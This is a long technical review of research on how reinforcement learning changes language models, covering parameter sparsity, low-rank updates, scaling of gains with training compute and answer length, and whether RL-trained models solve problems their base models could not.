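*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the parameters of a range of open models before and after RL and found that between 68.5% and 96% hadn't changed. Several of the models were trained on human preferences rather than with reasoning RL, but those trained on mathematics with GRPO or similar methods were within the same range. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RL directly from a pretrained model for more than 8,000 steps, the figure was 86%. After SFT, only 6% to 15% of parameters were unchanged.

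The changed parameters were spread over nearly all layers. Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two of the training runs, updating only the parameters that had changed the first time and freezing the rest. The new models did as well as the originals or slightly better, and every parameter ended up within 0.0001 of its value in the original run. This suggests that the frozen parameters played little part in the original training, although the full run was needed to identify them.

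#### The objection from low precision

Most of these models are stored in the bfloat16 format, which keeps only two or three significant digits of each number. A stored parameter near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy, but the stored value stays the same until that copy has moved by about half a step. Cai and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth for RL, which typically means that one update moves a parameter by about a millionth, so the stored value would change only after around 60 updates in the same direction. Their learning rate for SFT was ten times higher, so around 6 updates would be enough.

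Some of the "unchanged" parameters may therefore have moved by amounts too small to show. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *The Path Not Taken*. Mukherjee and colleagues had treated two values as equal if they differed by less than 0.00001, which overlooks real changes in very small parameters. Using a threshold that scales with each parameter's size, Zhu and colleagues found that 36% to 92% of parameters were unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT.

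The cleanest comparison is between two models trained from the same pretrained base, Qwen3-14B-Base, one with RL and the other with SFT, which reached a similar level in mathematics. RL left 68% of the parameters unchanged, compared with 19% for SFT. The lowest percentages of unchanged parameters for RL, 36% and 38%, came from two unusually long runs on a mixture of mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions.

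When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity went away. They also cite other researchers who found that it mostly disappears when the model is stored in a more precise format. RL therefore changes a large share of the parameters by very small amounts, rather than leaving most of them exactly as they were.

The structure that pretraining left in the parameters seems to determine where RL makes its visible changes. Precision doesn't explain where they fall. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from the same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they report, between 55% and 60% of the parameters that changed in at least one run of a pair changed in both, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance. They then scrambled two layers of another model without changing its outputs. In those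 layers, the overlap with the changes from an ordinary run fell to the level of chance.

#### Why the changes are small

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the small changes mainly to the model training on its own outputs. SFT of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on correct answers it had written itself left 91% of the parameters unchanged. Preference training on text unlike the model's own, which they count as a form of RL, left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the penalty for drifting from the reference model made hardly any difference to GRPO (68.8% unchanged without it, 69.8% with it).

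This makes sense, because a model already gives fairly high probability to the text it writes, so reinforcing that text takes only a small push. Zhu and colleagues derive a limit for a single update. If the update changes the model's output probabilities by at most $K$, measured by KL divergence, then a weight matrix (a table of parameters within a layer) can change by at most

$$\|\Delta W\| \le \sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

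where $\mu$ measures how strongly the outputs respond to the parameters. The limit applies to each small update, so thousands of updates could still add up to a large change.

In practice, RL changes the parameters very little in total. Cai and colleagues measured the norm of the changes, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. It averaged 0.01 for RL with DAPO, 10.75 for SFT and 21.24 for distillation. They describe the gap as one to two orders of magnitude, but by these figures it is three. A norm of 0.01 spread evenly over a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters would move each one by about 0.0000024. Rounding a parameter near 0.02 to bfloat16 can introduce an error 25 times as large as that.

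### Which part of the change improves reasoning

The change to a weight matrix is itself a matrix, $\Delta W$, and researchers can split it into simpler parts with a standard method called singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part detects one pattern $v_i$ in the layer's input and adds one pattern $u_i$ to the output, with strength $\sigma_i$. The rank of the matrix is the number of parts with a strength above zero. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, writing down one part takes about 8,200 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million for the whole matrix.

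Cai and colleagues took the strongest part of the change RL made to each matrix and added only that part to the base model. On average, the resulting model had 99% of the fully trained model's accuracy. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes from RL have more than 99% of the highest possible rank. These findings are compatible because rank counts every part, however weak, and most parts seem to contribute little to reasoning.

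But to get the 99% figure, Cai and colleagues scaled up the strongest part of the change about fivefold before adding it, because it made up only 19% of the change's size. They also divided the reconstructed model's accuracy by the trained model's, without subtracting the base model's accuracy from either. A model that scored 60% before RL and 80% after it would get 75% on this measure with no update at all.

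The same procedure worked very badly for SFT, with a relative accuracy of 2.5%. The base model alone would probably have scored higher, so the result may reflect damage from amplifying one part of a very large change more than it reflects how SFT distributes what the model learns.

Better evidence that RL needs few parameters comes from runs in which it could train only a few. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, in which the original weight matrices stayed frozen and RL trained only a small, low-rank matrix added to each. Even with a rank of one, this could match RL that trains all the parameters. We would expect this from the information argument, since the rewards contain little information to store.

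Cai and colleagues also found that the strongest part grew along a nearly straight line during training. They used the first 40% of a DAPO run to predict where the line would end, and moved the model straight there. Its average score on six tests rose from 46.3% to 53.3%, compared with 53.4% for the full run. The method did less well with two other algorithms, where it made up about half to two-thirds of the remaining gain. In these runs, much of the later training seems to have pushed the model further in a direction set early on.

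Much of the direction's effect may come from changing how the model begins an answer. Cai and colleagues took the first 20 tokens of answers from a model with only the strongest part added, and had the unchanged base model continue them. The base model then performed nearly as well as the fully trained model. The words on which the trained and base models differed were often openings such as "Alright", or turning points such as "But" and "Wait".

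#### Whether RL works through the base model's main directions

The same decomposition can be applied to the base model's own matrices. Their strongest parts, called principal directions, have the most influence on what a layer does. Zhu and colleagues found that RL barely changes these directions, while SFT shifts them noticeably. The parameters that RL changes also overlap less than chance would predict with those that matter most to the principal directions. When they let RL train only the half of the parameters most important to these directions, the model learned more slowly and performed worse than with any other selection they tried. Training only the parameters that were less important or very small, about 70% of the total, nearly matched training all the parameters.

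A more recent method appears to point the other way. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*, call it Subspace-Aligned Rewiring. They decompose both the base matrix and the change, keep the strongest parts of each (often the top 1%), and discard whatever in the change does not fit the base model's strongest input and output patterns. What remains can be written as a small table $M$ of new connections between patterns that the base model already uses:

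$$M = U^{\top}\,\Delta W_k\,V$$

$U$ and $V$ hold the base model's strongest output and input patterns, and $\Delta W_k$ holds the $k$ strongest parts of the change. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, all the tables together came to 0.58% of the model's size.

The table below gives average accuracy on the AIME before RL, after RL, and with the reduced change. The last column is calculated from the scores.

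| Model after RL | Share of rank kept | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Share of RL's gain kept (2024, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 1% | 31.7, 40.3, 40.2 | 24.0, 29.6, 29.0 | 99%, 89% |
| Polaris, 4B | 10% | 72.5, 78.8, 78.0 | 63.4, 75.2, 72.2 | 88%, 75% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think, 32B | 1% | 74.5, 79.6, 78.9 | 70.8, 75.8, 75.1 | 87%, 87% |
| OLMo 3 RL-Zero Math, 7B | 30% | 22.1, 50.2, 49.0 | 19.6, 36.9, 36.6 | 96%, 98% |

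Zhang and colleagues report preserving over 99% of performance. This is a fair description of the first three models' final scores on the 2024 problems, but the percentages are lower when measured as a share of the gain from RL. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so some of the variation is probably noise.

The first three models had learned to reason at length before the RL run. The fourth started from a base model without that specialised training, improved far more, and needed 30% of the rank. Keeping that many directions makes the test much weaker, because the method removes less. The method also failed to capture everything that a model called JustRL had learned in more than 4,000 steps, reaching about 43% on the 2024 problems, below the fully trained model's score. Zhang and colleagues add that the method is a poor fit for RL on code that starts directly from a base model, perhaps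 because the model has to learn new conventions for formatting code and using tools.

The results of Zhu and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues are in some tension, but they could both be true. Most of an RL update could lie outside the base model's principal directions while the small part inside them accounts for most of the gain on mathematics. New connections among the strongest patterns also needn't disturb the set of patterns as a whole, which is what Zhu and colleagues measured. Still, if the useful change happens in the principal directions, it's odd that steering RL towards them made training unstable in some of Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Zhang and colleagues describe the patterns as "atomic skills" that RL rewires, but they don't show that each pattern corresponds to a skill, and the decomposition would produce such patterns for any matrix.

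### What happens to stored knowledge

RL adjusts the same parameters that store a model's facts, so it would have to overwrite some of those facts to free up room. The typical changes look far too small for that. Models keep working when developers round their parameters to bfloat16, and by the estimate above, RL moves a typical parameter much less than this rounding does. GRPO also has no term that rewards forgetting, so a parameter that helps store a botanist's birthday will mostly stay where it is unless moving it makes right answers more likely.

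Rounding errors are random, however, while the changes from RL all push towards higher reward. If coordinated changes this small can raise a mathematics score by 20 points or more, they might also affect whether a model states a fact it has stored. That would change how the model uses its knowledge without increasing how much it can store.

Longer or broader RL training could displace more of a model's stored knowledge. The two long runs on mixed tasks changed more than 60% of the stored parameters, and outsiders can't examine the leading companies' largest RL runs because the companies don't publish the parameters. But in the open models that researchers have compared, RL leaves most stored knowledge in place, so it does not by itself free much capacity for reasoning.

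## How gains grow with training compute and with longer answers

RL changes a model's parameters so little that the size of the change is a poor predictor of what more training would achieve. A more direct way to find out is to keep training and plot the model's score against training compute. Several teams have published such curves, mostly for mathematics and programming. Scores rise on all of them, but researchers disagree about where the rise ends and how much of it comes from better parameters rather than longer answers, which make each use of the model more expensive.

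### A curve with a ceiling

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) measures how scores grow during RL, using experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). For comparison, it reports that the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours on a less powerful chip, or 3.75% of the compute used for its pretraining.

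Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters, after a stage of SFT, on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of these at random. After every 100 training steps, the model answered each of the 1,000 problems 16 times, and the share of right answers was its score. They then fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the scores:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

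$R_0$ is the starting score, and $R_C$ is the score after spending compute $C$. $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ is the steepness of the curve.

In one set of comparisons, the curve for their best recipe had a steepness of about 2. On such a curve, a model makes 10% of its total gain by a third of $C_{\text{mid}}$, half by $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 90% by three times $C_{\text{mid}}$. So 80% of the gain comes within a ninefold increase in compute, and training beyond that adds little.

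Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a 100,000-hour run, and it closely predicted scores in the second half. For Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours also predicted scores well up to 45,000. These extrapolations are fairly short, at twofold and about threefold. The fits exclude roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run because this makes them more stable.

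Khatri and colleagues mainly wanted to know which training choices raise the ceiling and which only help a model reach it sooner. Numerical precision had one of the largest effects. The software that samples rollouts and the software that updates the parameters compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and GRPO-style training depends on the ratio of those probabilities. Computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, well outside the 0.02 margin of error they estimated from three repeat runs.

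Replacing DAPO's training objective with newer ones also raised the ceiling, as did using more problems in each update. A token budget of about 32,000 instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Scout, the larger model, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.

Other choices mainly affected training speed. The model reached about the same ceiling much sooner when the chips that sample rollouts and the chips that train the model didn't have to wait for each other. Different ways of scaling the advantages gave similar results.

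The line between choices that affect the ceiling and choices that affect only speed isn't firm. Khatri and colleagues put the selection and ordering of problems in the second group, yet in one of their tests, dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling. A flaw may also matter less when the rest of the recipe is strong. Once they had combined all their best choices, undoing any one of them usually made little difference to the ceiling, even when they went back to DAPO's objective.

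The ceiling also applies only to one model and one set of problems. More compute in these runs meant training on the same problems again, so the 0.61 ceiling doesn't show where performance would level off with RL on new or harder problems.

### Curves without a visible ceiling

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied the size of the model. They trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters on 50,000 mathematics problems, starting both from purely pretrained models and from versions already trained to follow instructions. They measured the share $L$ of 500 held-out problems that each model got wrong, and fitted a straight line to its logarithm:

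$$\log L = -k\,\log C + E$$

The slope $k$ sets how fast errors fall as compute grows. For the pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, it was 0.068, so ten times the compute removed about 14.5% of the remaining errors. For the smallest model, ten times the compute removed less than 2%. Larger models generally improved faster, although the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved faster than the one with 3 billion. At any given amount of compute, training a larger model for fewer steps gave better results than training a smaller one for longer. Tan and colleagues suspect that pretraining gives larger models more for RL to build on.

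Even the best of these slopes is shallow. If it continued, halving the 14-billion-parameter model's errors would take about 27,000 times as much compute.

A shortage of new problems does not seem to have been the obstacle. When Tan and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed, using each problem up to 25 times did not significantly hurt performance. At 100 times, the model began to overfit and did worse on problems it had not practised.

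Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that during RL training of Meta's own model, pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems both rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Accuracy also rose smoothly on a held-out set. The evidence is limited, because this is a product announcement and Meta doesn't disclose how much compute a step took or which tasks were in the held-out set. The number of steps is also an imperfect measure of compute, because a step takes more compute when the model writes longer answers.

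Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy changes with answer length in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, a ByteDance study of competitive programming. They took a pretrained model with 36 billion parameters, gave it SFT on about 6,000 examples, and then used RL on about 10,000 programming problems. As training went on, the model wrote longer answers, and its accuracy on 456 contest problems rose linearly with the logarithm of average answer length. They describe this as a regularity of their own set-up and don't claim it is a general law.

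A straight line on a logarithmic axis means that each tenfold increase brings the same gain. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the line must bend eventually, but a run might end long before it does. The middle of a sigmoid is also nearly straight, so it's hard to tell from a short run whether a ceiling is near.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Qwen3-14B-Base, a purely pretrained model, for 200 steps and fitting both a straight line and a sigmoid to its scores. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable. The team then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The scores of a model trained on 48,000 mathematics problems stayed closer to the straight line. The scores of another, trained on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems, levelled off, and the sigmoid predicted its average score better. The paper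 also derives both curves mathematically, as approximations that hold over a limited range of compute.

| Study | Tasks scored | Horizontal axis | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | 1,000 held-out mathematics problems from the training collection | GPU-hours | Sigmoid with a ceiling |
| Tan and colleagues | 500 held-out mathematics problems from the training collection | Arithmetic operations | Errors fall by a constant percentage per tenfold increase |
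| Meta | Training problems, and a held-out set of undisclosed content | RL steps | Straight line against the logarithm on the training problems |
| Zhang, Guo and colleagues | 456 contest programming problems | Average answer length | Straight line against the logarithm |
| Cheng and colleagues | Mathematics, coding and planning tests | GPU-hours | Straight line or sigmoid, depending on the training problems |

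### Ord's estimate from OpenAI's charts

If a model's answers get longer as its score rises, the score alone doesn't show how much better the model has become at thinking for a given length of time. In the programming study, the ByteDance model had a token budget of 90,000 and levelled off at an accuracy of about 0.33, when its answers averaged around 70,000 tokens. In a second run, the researchers first used RL to train the model to judge whether other programs were correct, then gave it the same programming RL as before. This model reached about 0.38 with answers of similar length, so the extra 0.05 must have come from better parameters. Within each run, the effects of better parameters and longer answers are harder to separate, because training and answer length increased together.

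*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) estimates how much extra RL compute would improve OpenAI's models as much as a given increase in inference compute. Inference compute is the compute used to answer, and it grows with the length of the answer. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of accuracy on the AIME, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic and covered a hundredfold increase.

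A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase. Ord treats the second slope as half of the first. To produce the same gain $\Delta S$, the two must then grow by factors $f$ related as follows:

$$\Delta S \approx 30\,\log_{10} f_{\text{inference}} \approx 15\,\log_{10} f_{\text{RL}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad f_{\text{inference}} \approx \sqrt{f_{\text{RL}}}$$

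Ten times the RL compute therefore gives about the same gain as making answers three times longer. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the inference compute or 10,000 times the RL compute. Ord's figure of 10,000 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since using the unrounded 16.5 points gives about 4,300.

OpenAI's later charts fit this pattern. One from the launch of o3 covers a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, the first thousandfold from o1's training and the last tenfold from o3's. Over that range, accuracy on a version of the AIME rose from about 26% to 88%. Another chart shows that o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score, which is what Ord's rule predicts for ten times the RL compute. GPT-5 in turn needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on tests of software engineering and graduate-level science. Another tenfold increase in RL compute would fit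 this result, but Ord gives no figure for GPT-5's RL compute.

Growth in answer length is a better candidate for explaining the shallow slope than the small amount of information in RL's rewards. Ord notes that the two findings agree, but if RL were less efficient by a constant factor, the whole curve would move to the right on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. If answers lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. If scores also rise with the logarithm of the number of steps, the slope is half what it would be with answers of constant length.

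The steepness that Khatri and colleagues found looks very different. At a steepness of 2, a model goes from 20% to 80% of its total gain with only four times as much compute. But their curve describes a single run, with fixed problems and a fixed token budget, and shows how quickly that run approaches a modest ceiling. OpenAI's chart covers two models and starts from a tiny amount of RL, and outsiders don't know what else changed along the way. It may reflect a series of improvements that each raised the ceiling.

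### Why small beginnings made RL cheap

Increasing RL was at first a cheap way to improve reasoning models, because they used so little of it that multiplying the amount added little to the total cost of training. Ord illustrates this by supposing that o1's RL brought the total to 1.01 times the cost of pretraining. Ten times as much RL for o3 would then have brought it to only 1.1 times. Getting the same gain from longer answers would have tripled the cost of every answer.

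Scaling up RL adds little to total training compute only while RL uses much less compute than pretraining. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5, and another tenfold increase multiplies it by about 9.2. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that its RL compute had already matched its pretraining compute.

Ord also estimates how much RL compute would match one step in the GPT series, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each step used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Two earlier estimates, one from experiments on board games, suggest that matching a step takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. By the square-root rule, the same gain would take a million times as much RL compute. Ord calculates that, starting from Grok 4, this would mean replacing each of xAI's 200,000 chips with five data centres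 of 200,000 chips each and using five years of the world's electricity.

This is the weakest part of the estimate, because it multiplies two uncertain conversion rates and extends both far beyond the data. He made a more modest near-term forecast in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026. He guessed that developers could increase RL compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and tenfold again after that, since OpenAI had already done a pretraining run of that size for GPT‑4.5. By his rule, the two increases together would improve performance about as much as making answers ten times as long. He expected some slowdown during 2026, though not necessarily much.

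### Whether the first reasoning models gained from training or from length

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, asked how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model. They called this the compute-equivalent gain.

To estimate the equivalent gain in pretraining compute, they fitted a sigmoid relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their scores on a given test. They then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided it by the compute used to train GPT-4o, the model from which o1 probably started. The result was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and on the order of 10 on two mathematics tests. The training that turned GPT-4o into o1 probably added less than 20% to its compute, so a tenfold equivalent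 gain is very large.

Ho and Berg used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, to separate the gain due to reasoning training from the gain due to extended thinking, because users can switch its thinking on or off. They assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. With thinking on, its gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was around tenfold, though individual estimates fell between 1 and 100. With thinking off, the gain was about half as large on a logarithmic scale, so training and thinking each contributed a factor of roughly 3.

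Ord reanalysed the same data and found a less even split between the gains from training and the gains from longer answers. He plotted each model's score against the number of tokens it wrote. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different thinking lengths fell near a straight line, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score was only slightly below that line, so training added little at equal length. Most of the improvement came from writing answers about 30 times as long.

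The two analyses differ mainly because a model with extended thinking switched off can still reason in its ordinary answer. Ho and Berg found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with thinking off. On an AIME-style test, Ord found that each tenfold increase in length raised the model's score by about 30 points, so writing two to three times as much would add 9 to 14 points. Ho and Berg attributed those points to training, though they warn that their split of the gains depends on how much thinking the model does.

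Ord's accounting is the better one for someone who pays for tokens, but it is less convincing as a measure of what the model learned from RL, because the contributions of RL training and longer answers aren't independent. A model that rarely detects its own mistakes gains little from being allowed to write 30 times as much. If RL is what made the extra length useful, then the improvement from longer answers is also a result of RL, although users have to keep paying for it. Ord accepts that RL "unlocked" the longer answers, and suggests that this may turn out to be its main legacy for language models.

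To properly separate the effect of training from that of longer answers, an experiment would have to give the original model as many total tokens as the trained model uses, in one long answer or many short ones, and compare their performance. Experiments on coverage do something like this.

### Whether longer answers stay expensive

In a February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI agreed that the gains from RL come largely through longer answers. It also agreed that when a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer, letting it do so is often more efficient than doing more RL. But it added that RL has made models capable of tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference compute, such as many of the long software tasks that the research organisation METR uses to test AI systems.

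Its main objection is that the burden may not last, because the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold in a year. Epoch AI estimates that prices generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a job that first cost $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

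The trend has several causes. Cheaper chips and better software reduce the cost of each token, and developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones (distillation) and train models to reason more concisely. Epoch AI acknowledges that the trend may be slower than it looks, because small distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

Meta's report on Muse Spark describes RL that rewarded correct answers but penalised long thinking. On tests including the AIME, the model first improved by writing more, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved again as its answers grew longer. The middle phase shows that training can replace some of the length of the answers. The last phase fits Ord's view that further gains still require more tokens.

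Even with these savings, the most capable systems at any given time still need a lot of computation. Zhang, Guo and colleagues found that training on very long answers soon took an impractical amount of it. With answers averaging about 100,000 tokens, a single RL step took about four hours on 256 GPUs, or roughly 1,000 GPU-hours. They instead had the model write 16 solutions in parallel, then check and revise each one up to 16 times. Using 7.6 million tokens per problem, this system solved as many problems with one final answer as the model alone solved in at least one of 16 attempts.

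#### Bigger tasks and longer answers

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to how Ord counts costs. Models use more tokens on bigger jobs, just as people take more hours. The essay argues that a gain should count as inference scaling only if the cost rises as a share of what a person would charge for the same work. Suppose a model does a $100 job with $1 of tokens, and its successor does a $4,000 job with $40 of tokens. The successor's tokens cost 40 times as much, but in both cases the cost is 1% of the human price.

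In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that larger tasks take more tokens. They gave five models that had learned to reason by distillation from DeepSeek-R1 simple tasks of adjustable size, such as adding up a list of numbers. Correct answers grew longer as the tasks grew larger. Models with more parameters could handle longer lists, but did not consistently use fewer tokens for a list of the same size.

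The objection works well for tests in which newer models complete increasingly long jobs. It doesn't affect the AIME figures behind Ord's estimate, because AIME problems stay about the same size. When a model needs 100 times as many tokens to go from 20% to 80% on such a test, its cost rises relative to a person's.

#### How far to trust the slope

Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. The estimate uses slopes read from a handful of points on charts from which OpenAI had removed the compute values. Ord found a later version of the first chart that gives relative values and confirms that both axes cover a hundredfold increase. But nobody outside OpenAI knows the absolute amounts of compute, or whether the company changed its methods between points.

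Better methods may also make the slope steeper. Epoch AI cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which performance rose more than twice as steeply with the best recipe as with GRPO on comparable tests. If OpenAI doubled the slope of its own curve, a tenfold increase in RL would improve performance as much as a tenfold increase in answer length, and Ord's figure of 10,000 would fall to 100. OpenAI may have had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of its costs. However, these academic runs were far smaller than OpenAI's, and Khatri and colleagues found that methods that look better at small scale can do worse at large scale.

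Changes in the base model also probably make RL look more effective than it was. If o3 started from a newer base model than o1, which Ho and Berg think is very possible, a tenfold increase in RL was worth less than a threefold increase in answer length. Their own estimate may err in the opposite direction. Later GPT models also benefited from better pretraining methods, and the fitted curve includes those gains in the effect of compute, so it understates how much compute matching o1 would take.

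Published runs such as those of Khatri and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues avoid some of these problems because they keep the starting model fixed and report the compute. They are the best evidence that RL gains are regular enough to predict one doubling ahead. But they don't cover the scale at which companies now train, and Ord's rough exchange rate is one of the few public estimates for that scale.

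### Trained tasks and other tasks

Most of these curves are for mathematics problems, and the most carefully tested predictions are for problems from the same collection as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues chose such problems because they give the cleanest fit. Their largest runs also improved steadily on the 2024 AIME, and when they trained on mathematics and code together, scores in both subjects followed predictable curves.

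They also found a case in which the fitted curve was a poor guide to performance on other tests. When each update used few problems, the model's score on the held-out problems kept rising after its scores on other tests had stopped improving.

Predictions are less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. In Cheng and colleagues' extended runs, scores on mathematics tests were consistently close to the predictions, while scores on coding and planning were further off. Tan and colleagues found that as compute increased, their 14-billion-parameter model improved on four other sets of mathematics problems but only marginally on code and science questions, and got worse at logic puzzles.

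Ho and Berg give a more favourable picture of commercial models. When they averaged the scores of reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts, only about 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others showed a gain of more than 5 points. Guessing where a photograph was taken and writing fiction were among the tasks that improved least. They caution that benchmarks tend to consist of closed questions with easily checked answers, and reasoning models do best on these. They also compared finished products before and after reasoning training, so their results don't show whether more RL would continue to help.

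As far as Ord knows, OpenAI has published its RL training curves only for the AIME. Meta's held-out set might contain unfamiliar kinds of tasks, but the company doesn't describe it. None of these teams has published a curve showing that performance on tasks very different from mathematics and code keeps rising through several tenfold increases in RL compute.

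## Whether trained models solve problems their base models could not

A rising score doesn't show which problems a model has learned to solve. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 1%. After RL, it solves the first in 95% of attempts and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 47.5%, but the base model scores higher once each model gets eight or more attempts per problem. With 1,024 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems and the trained model solves only one, so pass@1024 falls from about 100% to 50%.

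### The crossing curves

Yue and colleagues found crossings like this in mathematics, programming and problems that include diagrams. For mathematics, they compared models that had only been pretrained (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion) with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO on school and competition problems. The six tests ranged from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to the 2024 AIME. Each model made at least 128 attempts at every problem, and 1,024 at each AIME problem, with a token budget of 16,384.

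The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Oat-Zero and DAPO, two models from stronger training recipes, began nearly 30% ahead of their base models on the AIME, but the base models overtook them too.

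For programming, the starting models were an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 and a model that had learned long reasoning by distillation from DeepSeek-R1, so both had already had further training. The curves behaved the same way, and guesswork is hardly a concern in programming because a program has to pass every test. The curves for a model that reads diagrams also behaved the same way.

The base models could solve almost all the problems that the trained models solved. On the AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

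#### The check for lucky guesses

Yue and colleagues checked by hand the reasoning in correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems and gave at least one answer with sound reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25, with sound reasoning for 23. For the AIME, the team first removed problems that the base model could sometimes get right without writing any reasoning, which left 18. The base model solved seven of the hardest problems, and its reasoning was sound on five, unsound on one and unclear on one. The trained model solved six, with sound reasoning on four.

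Such readings involve judgement. One of the two base-model answers that the paper prints as correct solves a problem about how many residents of a town own four kinds of object. The model uses the right formula, but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer is right. The response plainly shows the right method, but it would have counted as a failure if it had contained only one of the errors.

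Yue and colleagues also measured how much probability the base model gave to the trained model's answers to two AIME problems. The average per token was about as high as for the base model's own more typical answers. They take this as evidence that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning. The evidence is fairly weak, because an average over a thousand tokens could hide one unusual step in an otherwise ordinary argument.

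#### What happens as training continues

To follow coverage during training, the team ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B with 2,000 competition problems. The table gives pass@1 and then pass@256, in percent.

| Stage of training | Training problems | Held-out problems from the same collection | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 9.9, 67.2 | 10.2, 69.1 | 34.5, 96.2 |
| Step 150 | 26.1, 66.3 | 25.1, 68.3 | 74.4, 97.2 |
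| Step 300 | 33.6, 65.3 | 27.1, 66.6 | 75.4, 96.0 |
| Step 450 | 42.5, 64.3 | 28.3, 63.9 | 76.3, 95.4 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the held-out ones, while pass@256 on the held-out problems fell by more than 4. At 128 problems per step, the model had trained on each problem about 29 times by step 450, so some of the drop in pass@256 may come from overfitting to a small training set.

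The loss also depended on the RL algorithm. With Reinforce++, pass@256 ended about half a point above the base model's on all three sets. That gain is too small to count as new ability, but it suggests that RL need not shrink coverage. The stronger result is that none of the six algorithms the team tried clearly expanded it.

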